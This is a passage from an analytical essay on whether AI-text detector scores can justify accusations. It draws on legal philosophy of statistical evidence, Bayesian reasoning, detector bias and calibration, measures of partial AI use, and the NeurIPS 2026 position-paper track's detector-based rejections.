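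Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. Given a choice of legal systems for their children to live under, they would pick the one less likely to convict an innocent person, even if its verdicts were less sensitive. Their practical objection to statistical evidence, adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence, is about incentives. If 98% of a crowd are gatecrashers and the court convicts on that basis, a spectator gains nothing by buying a ticket. Likewise, a journal that penalised authors because of the 89% would give them no reason to write unaided, and a student whose natural style always triggers the detector has no reason to avoid AI. This objection is less absolute than Thomson's, since Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to reject statistical evidence where incentives don't suffer or something else matters more.

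Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, thinks the rodeo example misleads people because courts try a person for a particular act. The organisers can't say which of the 501 unpaid entries was A's, and the chance that any given one was A's is only 1 in 1,000. How specific the accusation is matters for AI use too. Before anyone looks at a score, the probability that AI helped somewhere in a biomedical paper from December 2025 is 89%, but the probability that it helped with a random 255-word extract is 40%. But Schauer doubts that the law should always insist on such detail. A driver who covers 130 miles in 105 minutes must have broken a 65 mph speed limit, even if nobody knows where.

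### The reply that all evidence is probabilistic

In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, Schmalbeck (1986) replies to Thomson that testimony that the taxi looked red is also uncertain, because witnesses lie and make mistakes. He thinks the Red Cab case is uncomfortable because the evidence is thin. If the accident happened during Red Cab's change of shifts, when half its taxis were off the road and 80% of its competitor's were out, Red Cab's share of the taxis on the street would be 48% instead of 60%. A court that had ruled out possibilities like this could put more trust in the 60%.

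The case that Schmalbeck found most troubling resembles an audit. Suppose 60% of taxpayers in one income bracket overstate their charitable donations by at least $500. He decided that the tax office may bill any taxpayer in that bracket for the tax on $500, because honest taxpayers can produce records that would outweigh the statistic. Honest writers often have less evidence, since someone who typed an essay in one sitting may have nothing to show except the finished file.

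Courts accept such evidence in some kinds of cases. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) notes that it is common in lawsuits over harm from toxic substances.

Schmalbeck is right that evidence isn't bad just because it is a number. A university that ignores detector scores but acts on a lecturer's hunch that an essay "sounds like ChatGPT" has replaced a measured error rate with an unmeasured one. But by Schmalbeck's own standard, the auditor should rule out the ways an average might not apply to this case, and a published false-positive rate isn't enough to do that.

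### What a score adds to what was known

Bayes' theorem separates the strength of a piece of evidence from what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if AI wrote the document, divided by its probability if a human did. For a test with 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. But that is an average over all scores above the threshold, and a particular score can be much weaker evidence. Suppose 2% of AI documents and 0.4% of human documents score just above the threshold. A score in that range has a likelihood ratio of only 5, but the document gets the same flag as one with a much higher score.

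In these terms, the 89% is entirely a prior probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars assign naked statistics like the rodeo's a likelihood ratio of 1, because an accuser could present them whatever the accused had done. Others argue that the ratio is higher or unknown.

The prosecutor's fallacy is to ignore how likely guilt was before the match was considered. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave it this name after talking to an experienced prosecutor. He reasoned that if a defendant shared the perpetrator's blood type and 10% of people have that type, the defendant was 90% likely to be guilty. By the same logic, if all lawyers and 10% of people in general own a briefcase, anyone with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. The probability of guilt also depends on the other evidence. If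 that evidence alone put it at 20%, the blood match multiplies the odds of 1:4 by 10, which gives 10:4, or 71%.

In AI detection, the fallacy is to read a 1% false-positive rate as a 1% chance that the flagged author is innocent. The romance-book moderator made this mistake with Pangram's rate.

Wording affects how often people make this mistake. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a robbery case in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's mask. Half read that an innocent suspect would have only a 2% chance of matching, and 16 of these 72 put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%. The other half read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, and only 3 answered 98%.

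However, 12 students in the second group gave the match no weight, compared with 6 in the first. Thompson and Schumann call this the defense attorney's fallacy. A student accused of using AI would commit it by arguing that a flag is worthless because a 1% false-positive rate produces 1,000 false flags in 100,000 honest essays. That argument fails because the flag still multiplies the odds that the student used AI by 90.

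### Judged by country

The formula requires a prior, and the obvious source is a population estimate. Suppose two biomedical papers from 2025 receive the same score, with a likelihood ratio of 5. One author works in Britain and the other in South Korea, and the auditor uses Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for those countries.

| | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of AI help | 28% | 85% |
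| Probability after the score | 66% | 97% |
| Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% | 49 | 3.4 |

The two texts could be identical word for word. A journal that acted at 95% would penalise the author in South Korea on this score alone, but would need evidence about 15 times as strong to penalise the author in Britain. An honest researcher in South Korea would therefore run a much higher risk of a false accusation because of what other researchers there do. (Even the 97% is only the probability that AI helped in some way, which may have been within the rules.)

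Authors can also be grouped by field, career stage or favourite journal, as well as by country. Each group has its own rate of AI use, and the statistics don't determine which rate to apply to a given author. This is called the reference-class problem. A common rule is to choose the narrowest group with reliable data, but an author may belong to several equally narrow groups, and estimates for narrow groups are less reliable. A one-point error in the projected trend would cut the British prior from 28% to about 16%, and the result for the British author from 66% to 49%.

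Using the same prior for everyone would at least treat authors alike. With the worldwide estimate of 68% from the same pool of words, both authors end up at 91%. If the country estimates are right, that is too high for the British author and too low for the South Korean one.

The auditor could instead ignore priors and require the same likelihood ratio for everyone. But the ratio also depends on a reference class, because it compares AI text with human text by some group of people. If a score occurs in 2% of AI texts, 0.4% of all human texts and 1% of human texts by people writing in a second language, the likelihood ratio is 5 when the comparison is with all human texts and 2 when it is with second-language texts. This problem is most serious when the evidence is weak. It also applies to witnesses, whose reliability depends on which other witnesses one compares them with.

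### Whether a planted phrase escapes

The prior hardly matters when the likelihood ratio is large enough. An unaided ICML review that contains eight of the organisers' phrases has about a 1 in 500 million chance of matching the planted pair. If the audit caught one AI user in six, the likelihood ratio is more than 80 million. Whether the prior is 28% or 85%, the probability that the reviewer used AI is then practically 100%.

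The true likelihood ratio must be much smaller, because the manual checks could miss an innocent explanation other than coincidence. If that happened with one honest review in 10,000, the ratio would be about 1,700, which would still raise a prior of 28% to more than 99%.

A planted phrase also does well on the philosophers' tests, because its presence depends on what happened to this particular document. If a model read the file, that explains why the phrase is in the review, so the phrase is individualized evidence in Thomson's sense. It is also sensitive evidence, for much the same reason that Enoch and colleagues give for DNA from a crime scene. The phrase would almost certainly be absent if the reviewer had worked unaided, and this is true of every reviewer, including one who writes exactly like ChatGPT. Reviewers who obey the ban can expect to avoid a flag, which gives them a reason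 to obey it.

Enoch and colleagues also observe that when a statistic misleads, people can accept that some errors were bound to happen, but when a witness turns out to be wrong, they want to know why. Similarly, a company whose detector flags a human-written essay can point to the detector's error rate, but if a planted phrase turned up in a review written without AI, people would ask how it got there.

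Some philosophers would still object, because an audit of 53,000 reviews resembles a "cold hit", in which the police find a suspect by searching a DNA database and have little other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether such a match is any better as evidence than the statistic about the prisoners in the yard. Whichever side is right, a reviewer flagged by a planted phrase can't object that the error rate comes from people who write differently.

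### Three detectors that agree

An accuser with a weak score may try to strengthen the case by running more detectors. Their false-positive rates can be multiplied together only if the detectors make their mistakes on human texts independently. If they do, three detectors that each have a 1% false-positive rate would all flag the same human text only one time in a million.

Two criminal cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how badly such multiplication can go wrong. After a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, the prosecution multiplied the frequencies of a beard, a moustache, a blonde woman, a ponytail and other features to get odds of 1 in 12 million, even though men with beards often have moustaches. At Sally Clark's trial in England, a paediatrician squared the 1 in 8,543 chance of one death from sudden infant death syndrome to get a 1 in 73 million chance of two in the same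 family, even though siblings share genes and a home. Both juries convicted, but higher courts overturned the verdicts.

Detectors can share a weakness in the same way. Suppose 1% of people write in a very even style that each of three detectors flags 90% of the time, while each detector flags only 0.1% of everyone else's texts. Each detector then has a false-positive rate of about 1%, but all three flag 0.73% of human texts, which is 7,300 times the rate you would get by multiplying their false-positive rates. If each detector catches 90% of AI texts, independently of the others, three flags have a likelihood ratio of 100. A single flag has a ratio of 90, so the other two add almost no evidence.

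Real detectors can fail on the same texts. The two Pangram models that Visokay and colleagues compared, for example, missed some of the same AI text. Shared training data or methods could also cause detectors to produce the same false positives.

A second piece of evidence helps much more if it can't go wrong for the same reason as the first. An even writing style may raise a detector score, but it doesn't put nonexistent papers in the reference list. If such references had a likelihood ratio of 20, independent of the score, then multiplying by the score's ratio of 5 would give a combined ratio of 100. That would raise the probability for the British author from 28% to 97%, the same as the South Korean author's probability based on the score alone.

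## Whether human writing can be known well enough

A detector's guarantee is only as good as the sample of human writing it is based on. Whether an auditor can collect a good enough sample depends partly on what the guarantee has to cover. Conformal calibration limits how often a detector flags human documents on average, across everyone who might have written them. It doesn't guarantee that limit for each group of writers, let alone for each writer.

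### An average of 1%

Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of documents by 95% of writers, and 18.1% of documents by the other 5%. The average is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 18.1% = 1%,

so the detector meets a 1% target. Over ten documents, with independent errors, someone in the large group has a 1% chance of at least one false flag, and someone in the small group has an 86% chance. In an audit of 1,000 people with ten documents each, about 90 of the 100 expected false flags fall on the same 50 people.

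Correcting for the number of tests reduces false flags but does not spread them more evenly. With a Bonferroni correction for ten documents, the auditor tightens the threshold until the average false-flag rate is 0.1%. If the remaining false flags all fall on the small group, its members face a 2% risk per document, or 18% over ten.

A correction for the whole collection lowers everyone's risk much further, but it keeps the family-wise error rate (FWER) at its target only if the collection has the same mix of writers as the calibration set. For 10,000 documents and an FWER of 5%, the average false-positive rate has to be 0.0005%. If all the false positives come from a group that makes up one in twenty writers, the rate for that group is 0.01%. An audit of 10,000 documents written only by that group then has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, instead of 5%.

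The auditor has to calibrate within each group to get a guarantee for that group. A guarantee for one writer requires documents by that writer, and a conformal test with a 1% cut-off needs at least 99 of them.

### Non-native writers

The worry that real detectors behave this way goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), which tested seven detectors. On average, they flagged 61.3% of 91 English exam essays by Chinese students, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 exam essays, according to Schnell, and 89 of the 91 got at least one flag. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most.

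The 18 essays had low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the average rate at which detectors flagged them fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI edits. Liang also describes the reverse experiment, in which simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made detectors flag them more often.

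Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same two sets of essays. It flagged 23.1% of the exam essays and none of the American ones. The gap is much smaller than in 2023, but still large. Perplexity no longer explains it, since Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were.

The same team found no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech. They tested Plagramme and two detectors they had trained on texts from the Czech National Corpus.

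| Human-written Czech texts | Word-frequency classifier | Fine-tuned language model | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech National Corpus | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.4% | 15.2% | 2.0% |
| Online news, 2021 | 3.4% | 27.8% | 6.0% |
| Essays by native schoolchildren | 6.2% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Essays by non-native writers | 8.7% | 47.6% | 2.0% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 80.2% | 66.2% | 4.0% |

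The language model's apparent bias against non-native writers depended on a formatting difference. Its false-positive rate was 47.6% for non-native writers and 28.4% for schoolchildren, but the schoolchildren's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which the model had apparently learned to treat as a sign of human writing. With ordinary spaces, its false-positive rate on the schoolchildren's essays was 57.6%, higher than for non-native writers.

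Al Ali and colleagues suggest that a limited vocabulary makes text by learners of Czech more predictable, while their many grammatical errors make it less predictable. In Czech, with its complicated word endings, the errors have the larger effect. Plagramme's results are reassuring but imprecise. It was tested on at most 100 texts of each kind, so its 2% and 1% represent two essays and one, and the test could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points.

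Other results in English are also mixed. Schnell describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the study found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues tested 16 detectors on student essays for *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025). Their employer, the security company Pindrop, reports that most of the detectors flagged English learners' essays more often than native speakers', but that the effect was usually small.

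The choice of detector can matter more than the writer's group. In *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, one detector correctly classified 65% of human texts by American Indian writers and 82% to 87% of those by every other racial group. Another correctly classified fewer than 30% for every group.

Group differences in detector scores may also come from writing conditions rather than from the writers themselves. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that tightly regulated conditions could raise scores and so explain part of the measured gap between groups. The same explanation could apply to the 2023 comparison, because the Chinese students were taking a language exam and the American essays came from a different programme for younger pupils. If this explanation is right, an auditor who calibrates by native language alone has chosen the wrong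 groups.

### When new documents differ from the calibration set

In the Czech table, genre matters far more than native language. The word-frequency classifier's false-positive rate was 1% on texts from the corpus that supplied its training data, and 80% on thesis abstracts that students wrote before ChatGPT. This mismatch, called distribution shift, breaks exchangeability, the assumption that lets an auditor rank a new document among old ones. A larger sample of the old texts doesn't fix this. Liang and Li (2026) prove in *Steer-to-Detect* that their detector's false-positive rate approaches its target as the calibration set grows, but also that false positives and false negatives can both become more common when the texts change.

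Detector scores can shift within one genre. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores in abstracts outside science and engineering, while abstracts full of symbols scored lower even after AI had rewritten them.

Even human editing can change a detector's false-positive rate. *Style as a Confound* compares manuscripts by non-native English speakers with versions corrected by professional editors, so the author and content stay the same. On texts from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% for the detector Fast-DetectGPT and lowered it from 16.7% to 7.6% for the detector MAGE. A threshold set on unedited manuscripts would therefore be too lenient or too strict for edited ones, depending on the detector.

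This study is weaker evidence against calibrated detectors than its headline range of 0% to 100% suggests. It applied a threshold of 0.5 to all 13 detectors without calibrating any of them, and a detector that flags everything at 0.5 might work well at another threshold. The study also tested no commercial detectors. It included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure a gap between native and non-native speakers.

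A detector's false-positive rate can vary with passage length, even within a fairly narrow range of lengths. When Janga and Zhan set one threshold for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens, targeting a false-positive rate of 5%, the Binoculars detector's actual rate was 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

### What the detectability theorems assume

These tests measure particular detectors. A theoretical dispute that began in 2023 is about what any detector could achieve. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, start from the inequality

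power ≤ false-positive rate + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. The proof is short. TV is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts, and the texts that a detector flags are one such set. Power of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1% therefore requires a TV of at least 0.89. The inequality also limits the AUROC, which is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, to

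½ + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.2, even the best detector can't get above 68%.

This theorem holds for any two distributions, but it applies to one text at a time. People who draw a pessimistic forecast from it also assume that better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with toy data and with four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, where the estimated TV fell as the models grew. They acknowledge that a precise analysis is difficult, and to make the estimate possible they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and ignored differences within each group. GPT-2 is also a poor guide to chat models, which overuse certain words distinctively enough for the pattern to show up across whole collections.

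The inequality also means that TV is at least a detector's power minus its false-positive rate. If Pangram's published error rates for its latest model are right, the TV between the human and AI texts in its tests was at least 0.996. For that mix of texts, the theorem's limit on detection is easily high enough to allow a good detector.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that an auditor often has more than one text. If n samples come independently from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI distributions for the whole set approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Reaching a given AUROC takes on the order of 1/TV² samples, where TV is the distance for a single sample.

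Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of AI sentences. One sentence gives almost no evidence of whether AI wrote it, but a test that counts the feature in about 320 independent sentences has 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate. If the gap is 5 points instead of 10, the test needs about 1,300 sentences. In one of the paper's experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

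The reply assumes that all the samples come from one source and that the distributions of human and AI writing are both known. A second theorem allows dependent samples but requires more of them. These conditions may hold for a social media account with thousands of posts, the paper's own example, but they don't hold for a student's single essay, which may include a few AI paragraphs. As Schnell points out, the two results are compatible. One describes what happens as human and AI writing become more similar, and the other describes how much evidence is needed to exploit any remaining difference.

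More text can make a false flag more likely for an unusual writer. Suppose a person uses the feature in 58% of sentences without AI help. If the auditor sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on average human writing, the test flags this person's work about a quarter of the time with 100 sentences, 70% of the time with 320, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000. Additional text strengthens the evidence that the author isn't average, which the test treats as evidence of AI. Calibrating on long texts by many people would raise the threshold but also reduce the test's power.

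### One unknown student

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, builds this problem into the theory. A university that receives an essay doesn't know how that particular student writes, so it has to consider a whole family of human distributions. Applying the earlier inequality to one group gives

group's false-positive rate ≥ power − TV between the group's writing and AI text.

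If 10% of students write so much like AI that the total variation distance between their writing and AI text is 0.05, a detector with 80% power must flag at least 75% of their honest essays. That is 7.5% of all honest essays, even if the detector never flags an honest essay by anyone else. If the university requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student, power can't exceed 6%.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on the 0.05, which nobody has measured. Garland calls the numbers illustrative and argues that an overlap of 5% to 20% of students is plausible, partly because of the 61.3% false-positive rate from 2023. That inference is weak, because a high rate may mean that a group writes like AI or only that the detector is bad. Plagramme's 23.1% on the same essays suggests that bad detectors were a large part of the problem. Garland makes a similar point, warning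 that one classifier's failure to separate two kinds of text doesn't prove that they are close.

The result rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable writer. If one person's unaided prose has the same distribution as AI text, any detector that wrongly flags at most 1% of that person's essays also catches at most 1% of AI essays. How closely real people's writing resembles AI text probably depends on the assignment. Garland expects more overlap in a 500-word summary of a set article than in a personal reflection.

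*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that no detector design can remove the bias. It claims that detectors mostly measure how typical a text is, so the property that causes the unfair flags also makes detection work. The Czech results are evidence against this as a general rule. When human and AI texts were analyzed separately, all the detectors' scores correlated only weakly on average with predictability, and Plagramme still misclassified few human texts.

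### The cost of better calibration

Calibrating each group separately deals with the problem directly but takes a lot of data. Garland recommends that universities measure false positives by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of assignment before using a detector. Two language groups, five programmes, three years and four types of assignment make 120 combinations. Showing that a combination's false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 human essays, even if the detector flags none of them, so the university would need 36,000. Testing each attribute separately would take fewer essays, but Pindrop warns that bias is most dangerous where attributes intersect.

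Xie and colleagues offer a way to pool small sets of essays from different past assignments. For each assignment, the teacher calculates the fraction of essays with a signal at least as strong as the new one. The p-value is

(1 + sum of these fractions) / (K + 1),

where K is the number of past assignments. This works if the new assignment is exchangeable with the old ones, so that it could have been any of them. But the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(K + 1), so a 5% cut-off requires at least 19 past assignments, however many essays each one has. The guarantee is also an average over assignments, and the rate for a particular one may be higher.

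Separate thresholds also raise a question of fairness. A detector could flag an essay from a native speaker but not the same essay from a non-native speaker, and students would have a reason to claim to belong to the group with the more lenient threshold. An auditor who doesn't want to ask which group a writer belongs to can compare each document with every group and use the largest p-value, as Zhou and colleagues do for texts from an unknown domain. This protects all the groups in the calibration data, but the detector will miss more AI text.

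A detector that abstains on short texts may rarely give a verdict. Even when Janga and Zhan lowered the required power to 30%, all three of their detectors abstained on every passage of 100 tokens or fewer. Abstention also doesn't help someone whose long essays look like AI text.

Recent calibration data would reflect changes in human writing, including any vocabulary people pick up from AI, but it is hard to find recent text that is certainly human. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram's AUROC for telling AI-modified abstracts from originals was 0.98 for 2013–2015 and 0.91 for 2023–2025. Some of the recent originals may contain AI text, so it is unclear how much human writing has changed.

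Contaminated calibration data mostly protects the guilty. If 5% of the supposedly human documents are AI-written and the auditor sets the threshold to flag 1% of the set, then

5% × power + 95% × false-positive rate = 1%,

so power can't exceed 20% on AI text of the same kind, however good the detector is. A university could have students write under supervision instead, but then it would be calibrating on exam prose and testing coursework.

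Garland also suggests building a profile of each student from earlier work. A guarantee for one writer would still take 99 documents, but a few can help. In the example at the start of this section, a member of the small group has an 86% chance of at least one flag on ten old essays, compared with 1% for anyone else. If a student's ten old essays are all clean, the student's chance of belonging to the small group falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the expected false-positive rate on the next essay falls from 1% to about 0.2%. This works only if the old essays are certainly the student's own and resemble the new one in genre and length, and a first-year student may have no such essays.

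## What counts as AI use: edited text and the NeurIPS position papers

An auditor who calibrates a detector on human writing must first decide whether a person's draft that a model has edited counts as human, since many documents are now produced this way. Karr and colleagues had a model refine 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, then ran Pangram 3.2 on both versions. Pangram flagged none of the originals and 64% of the refined ones. That 64% is the detector's power if a journal bans AI editing, but if the journal allows editing, it is a false-positive rate far too high to act on.

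Even the label "editing" is debatable, because the prompt asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and make at least some changes, which goes beyond fixing grammar. Authors and editors might disagree about whether this is copy-editing or rewriting.

### Measures of degree

Yes-or-no labels work poorly for text that mixes human and AI writing. In *PaLD*, Lei, Hsu and Chen (2025) had a language model overwrite two human texts a bit at a time. A standard classifier still labelled one text as human when AI had written 75% of it, but labelled the other as AI when AI had written 25%. Researchers have therefore proposed several measures of the degree of AI use.

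The simplest measure is the share of flagged passages. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) runs Pangram 3.3 on whole books, flags every passage with any label other than "Human Written", and classes a book as having substantial AI text if more than 25% of its passages are flagged. If a model had lightly edited every page of a book, the book could score 100% under this way of counting, but 0% if only passages labelled as fully AI counted.

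Lei and colleagues estimate the proportion of a text's characters that AI wrote. They delete sentences from human texts, have GPT-4o fill the gaps, and record which detector scores each proportion tends to produce. They then use Bayes' theorem to infer the likely proportions for a new text from its score. For example, they might find an 85% probability that AI wrote 33% of the text, give or take 12 percentage points. The method assumes that each sentence has one author, so it suits texts with pasted AI sentences better than human texts that AI has polished.

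Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, measure how far AI changed the wording. Their editing scope Q is the fraction of words that AI changed or added, their editing intensity M is the average size of those changes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overall magnitude is

S = Q × M.

S is 0.2 both when AI lightly rewords 80% of a text, with an intensity of 0.25, and when it replaces 20% of the text with entirely new words. Deleted words don't count, so a model that improves a paper by cutting a third of it adds nothing to S.

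Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, ask how much of the information in a text came from the person. If y is the text and x is what the person gave the model, the human contribution is

(I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y).

Here I(y) is the −log of the probability the model assigns to the text, and I(y|x) is the same measure when the model is given the prompt x. If a text carries 1,000 bits, but only 300 given the prompt, the person contributed 70%. Auditors rarely have the prompt, and without it the method can estimate only the minimum a person must have contributed.

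These measures can differ widely for the same paper. If an author writes a paper and has a model reword every sentence without changing the argument, the share of flagged passages could be 100% and S might be 0.2, while the human contribution would still be high. The proportion that AI wrote is unclear because both the author and the model contributed to every sentence.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) separates the source of the ideas from the source of the prose, which gives four combinations. It doesn't score Pangram 4.1 on human ideas in AI prose, the combination central to the best-documented dispute over mass rejections.

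### A rule that allowed copy-editing

The Position Paper Track at NeurIPS takes papers that argue for a view. For 2026, its chairs required the final paper to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes. Authors had to declare how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The chairs describe how they enforced it in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026).

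The chairs ran Pangram 3.3.2 on every submission. By default, Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and gives each one a score from 0 to 1. A window counts as AI-generated if it scores above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows that do. A paper can therefore score 100% even if people wrote some of the sentences in every window.

The chairs describe the window score as a probability that the window contains AI text. *Pangram 3.3*, the company's model card (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), instead divides the scores into levels of AI use: up to 0.25 is human, 0.25 to 0.5 is lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderately AI-assisted, and 0.75 or more is AI. To train this kind of model, Pangram applied 303 editing prompts to human texts and labelled each result with the amount of AI editing in it. A score of 0.75 is therefore a level of AI involvement,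 not a 25% chance that a person wrote the window. Such a score suits a rule about how much AI use is allowed, but the chairs still had to find out where on the scale copy-editing ends.

They compared the submissions with papers from other venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

| Papers | Number | Score 50% or more | Score 90% or more | Score 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
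| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

### Smaller windows

Large windows can exaggerate AI use. If one AI paragraph is enough for a detector to flag a 300-word window, a paper with one such paragraph on every page could score close to 100%. In trials with Pangram 4.1, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed.

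The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%.

The other 30% of papers could still be AI-written, because the detector also misses more AI text in short windows. The chairs tested it on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. With default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, the average score was 91%, seven papers scored at least 90%, and none scored 100%. An AI-written paper with many windows is unlikely to get a perfect score. If each window independently has a 91% chance of being flagged, a paper with 55 windows has a 0.6% chance of scoring 100%.

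With 50-word windows, the average score of the ten papers fell to 62%. Those windows are also shorter than the 75-word minimum Pangram (2026) gives for version 3.1. The chairs settled on 100-word windows.

Missed AI text probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If ChatGPT had written all of the 42.7% from start to finish, and seven in ten such papers reach 90%, then about 30% of submissions should still have scored that high. Only 12.7% did. Many of the others were probably mixtures, or contained AI text that was harder to detect than the ten samples. (Ten samples give a very rough estimate. The true rate could be as low as 35%, which would leave 15% of submissions.)

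### Who was rejected

The chairs combined the scores with other information about the authors.

| Outcome | Paper score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without ordinary appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected without ordinary appeal | 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above the threshold, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
| Rejected without ordinary appeal | 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 |
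| Asked for proof, otherwise rejected | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

The first three rows add up to the 178 rejections the chairs announced, or 18.4% of submissions. The thresholds must refer to 100-word windows, because more than 400 papers scored at least 90% with default windows.

The published numbers don't fit together easily, however. If 12.7% of 969 submissions scored at least 90%, that is about 123 papers, and the first rule should have rejected all of them. The table lists only 77. The other 46 could be in the next two rows, if the chairs listed papers that met several rules under the one with the extra condition. But 123 papers and 12.7% are also exactly the figures for the group asked for proof, which scored below 90%. That may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong place. The chairs published no list of scores that would settle it. (They also give the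 number of submissions as both 969 and 971, which makes no practical difference.)

With 100-word windows, Pangram flagged at least half the text in 62.3% of submissions, or about 604. The chairs acted against 301 papers, so about 300 others with scores of at least 50% faced no action. If the chairs applied their rules consistently, those papers came with a declaration of some AI use. For scores between 50% and 80%, the declaration could therefore determine whether the chairs acted. This rewards honesty, but two papers with the same amount of AI prose could get different outcomes.

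The condition about other submissions could also hurt co-authors, because someone with a paper at 85% lost the usual chance to submit proof if a co-author had another submission rejected.

### What zero errors can prove

Pangram flagged none of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022, which predate ChatGPT's release. The earlier rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of error-free documents, comes from the chance of no errors on n independent human papers, which is (1 − f)^n if the false-positive rate is f. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

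f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 159 papers without an error, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 1.9%. If people had written all 969 submissions unaided, a rate that high would produce about 18 false flags. To support a rate below 0.1% this way, the chairs would have needed about 3,000 papers without an error.

There is some reason to think the true rate is far below 1.9%, because none of the 159 papers scored even 50%, so scores of 90% should be rarer still. However, the chairs report this control only for default windows but made their decisions with 100-word windows. The 2022 papers also contain none of the AI copy-editing that the rule allowed in 2026.

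To test how Pangram treats different kinds of AI assistance, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 do everything from proofreading it to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible edits, but none of the permissible ones and no passage in which AI had written 20% or less. With ten passages, however, zero errors is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%, and editing the same passages in several ways doesn't add new authors to the sample.

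A paper needed far more than one flagged window to face consequences, which protects an author who had AI polish a few paragraphs. It protects an author who put the whole paper through the same prompt much less, because a prompt that triggers the detector once may trigger it on every page. When Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve prose, Pangram 3.2 flagged between 64% and 80% of the results, depending on the period. They used an earlier version of Pangram and a different editing model, so the two tests don't contradict each other. Together, the tests suggest that flags begin somewhere between light copy-editing and general improvement. The chairs listed heavy line editing, structural rewriting and translation as only borderline permissible.

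The 2025 dataset papers are better evidence on ordinary AI polishing than the ten passages. About 8 of the 996 scored 90% or more. If half of the papers had been copy-edited with AI and all 8 flags were mistakes, the false-positive rate for copy-edited papers would be 1.6%. But nobody knows how many were copy-edited with AI, and editing habits may have changed by 2026.

### The rate below 0.1%

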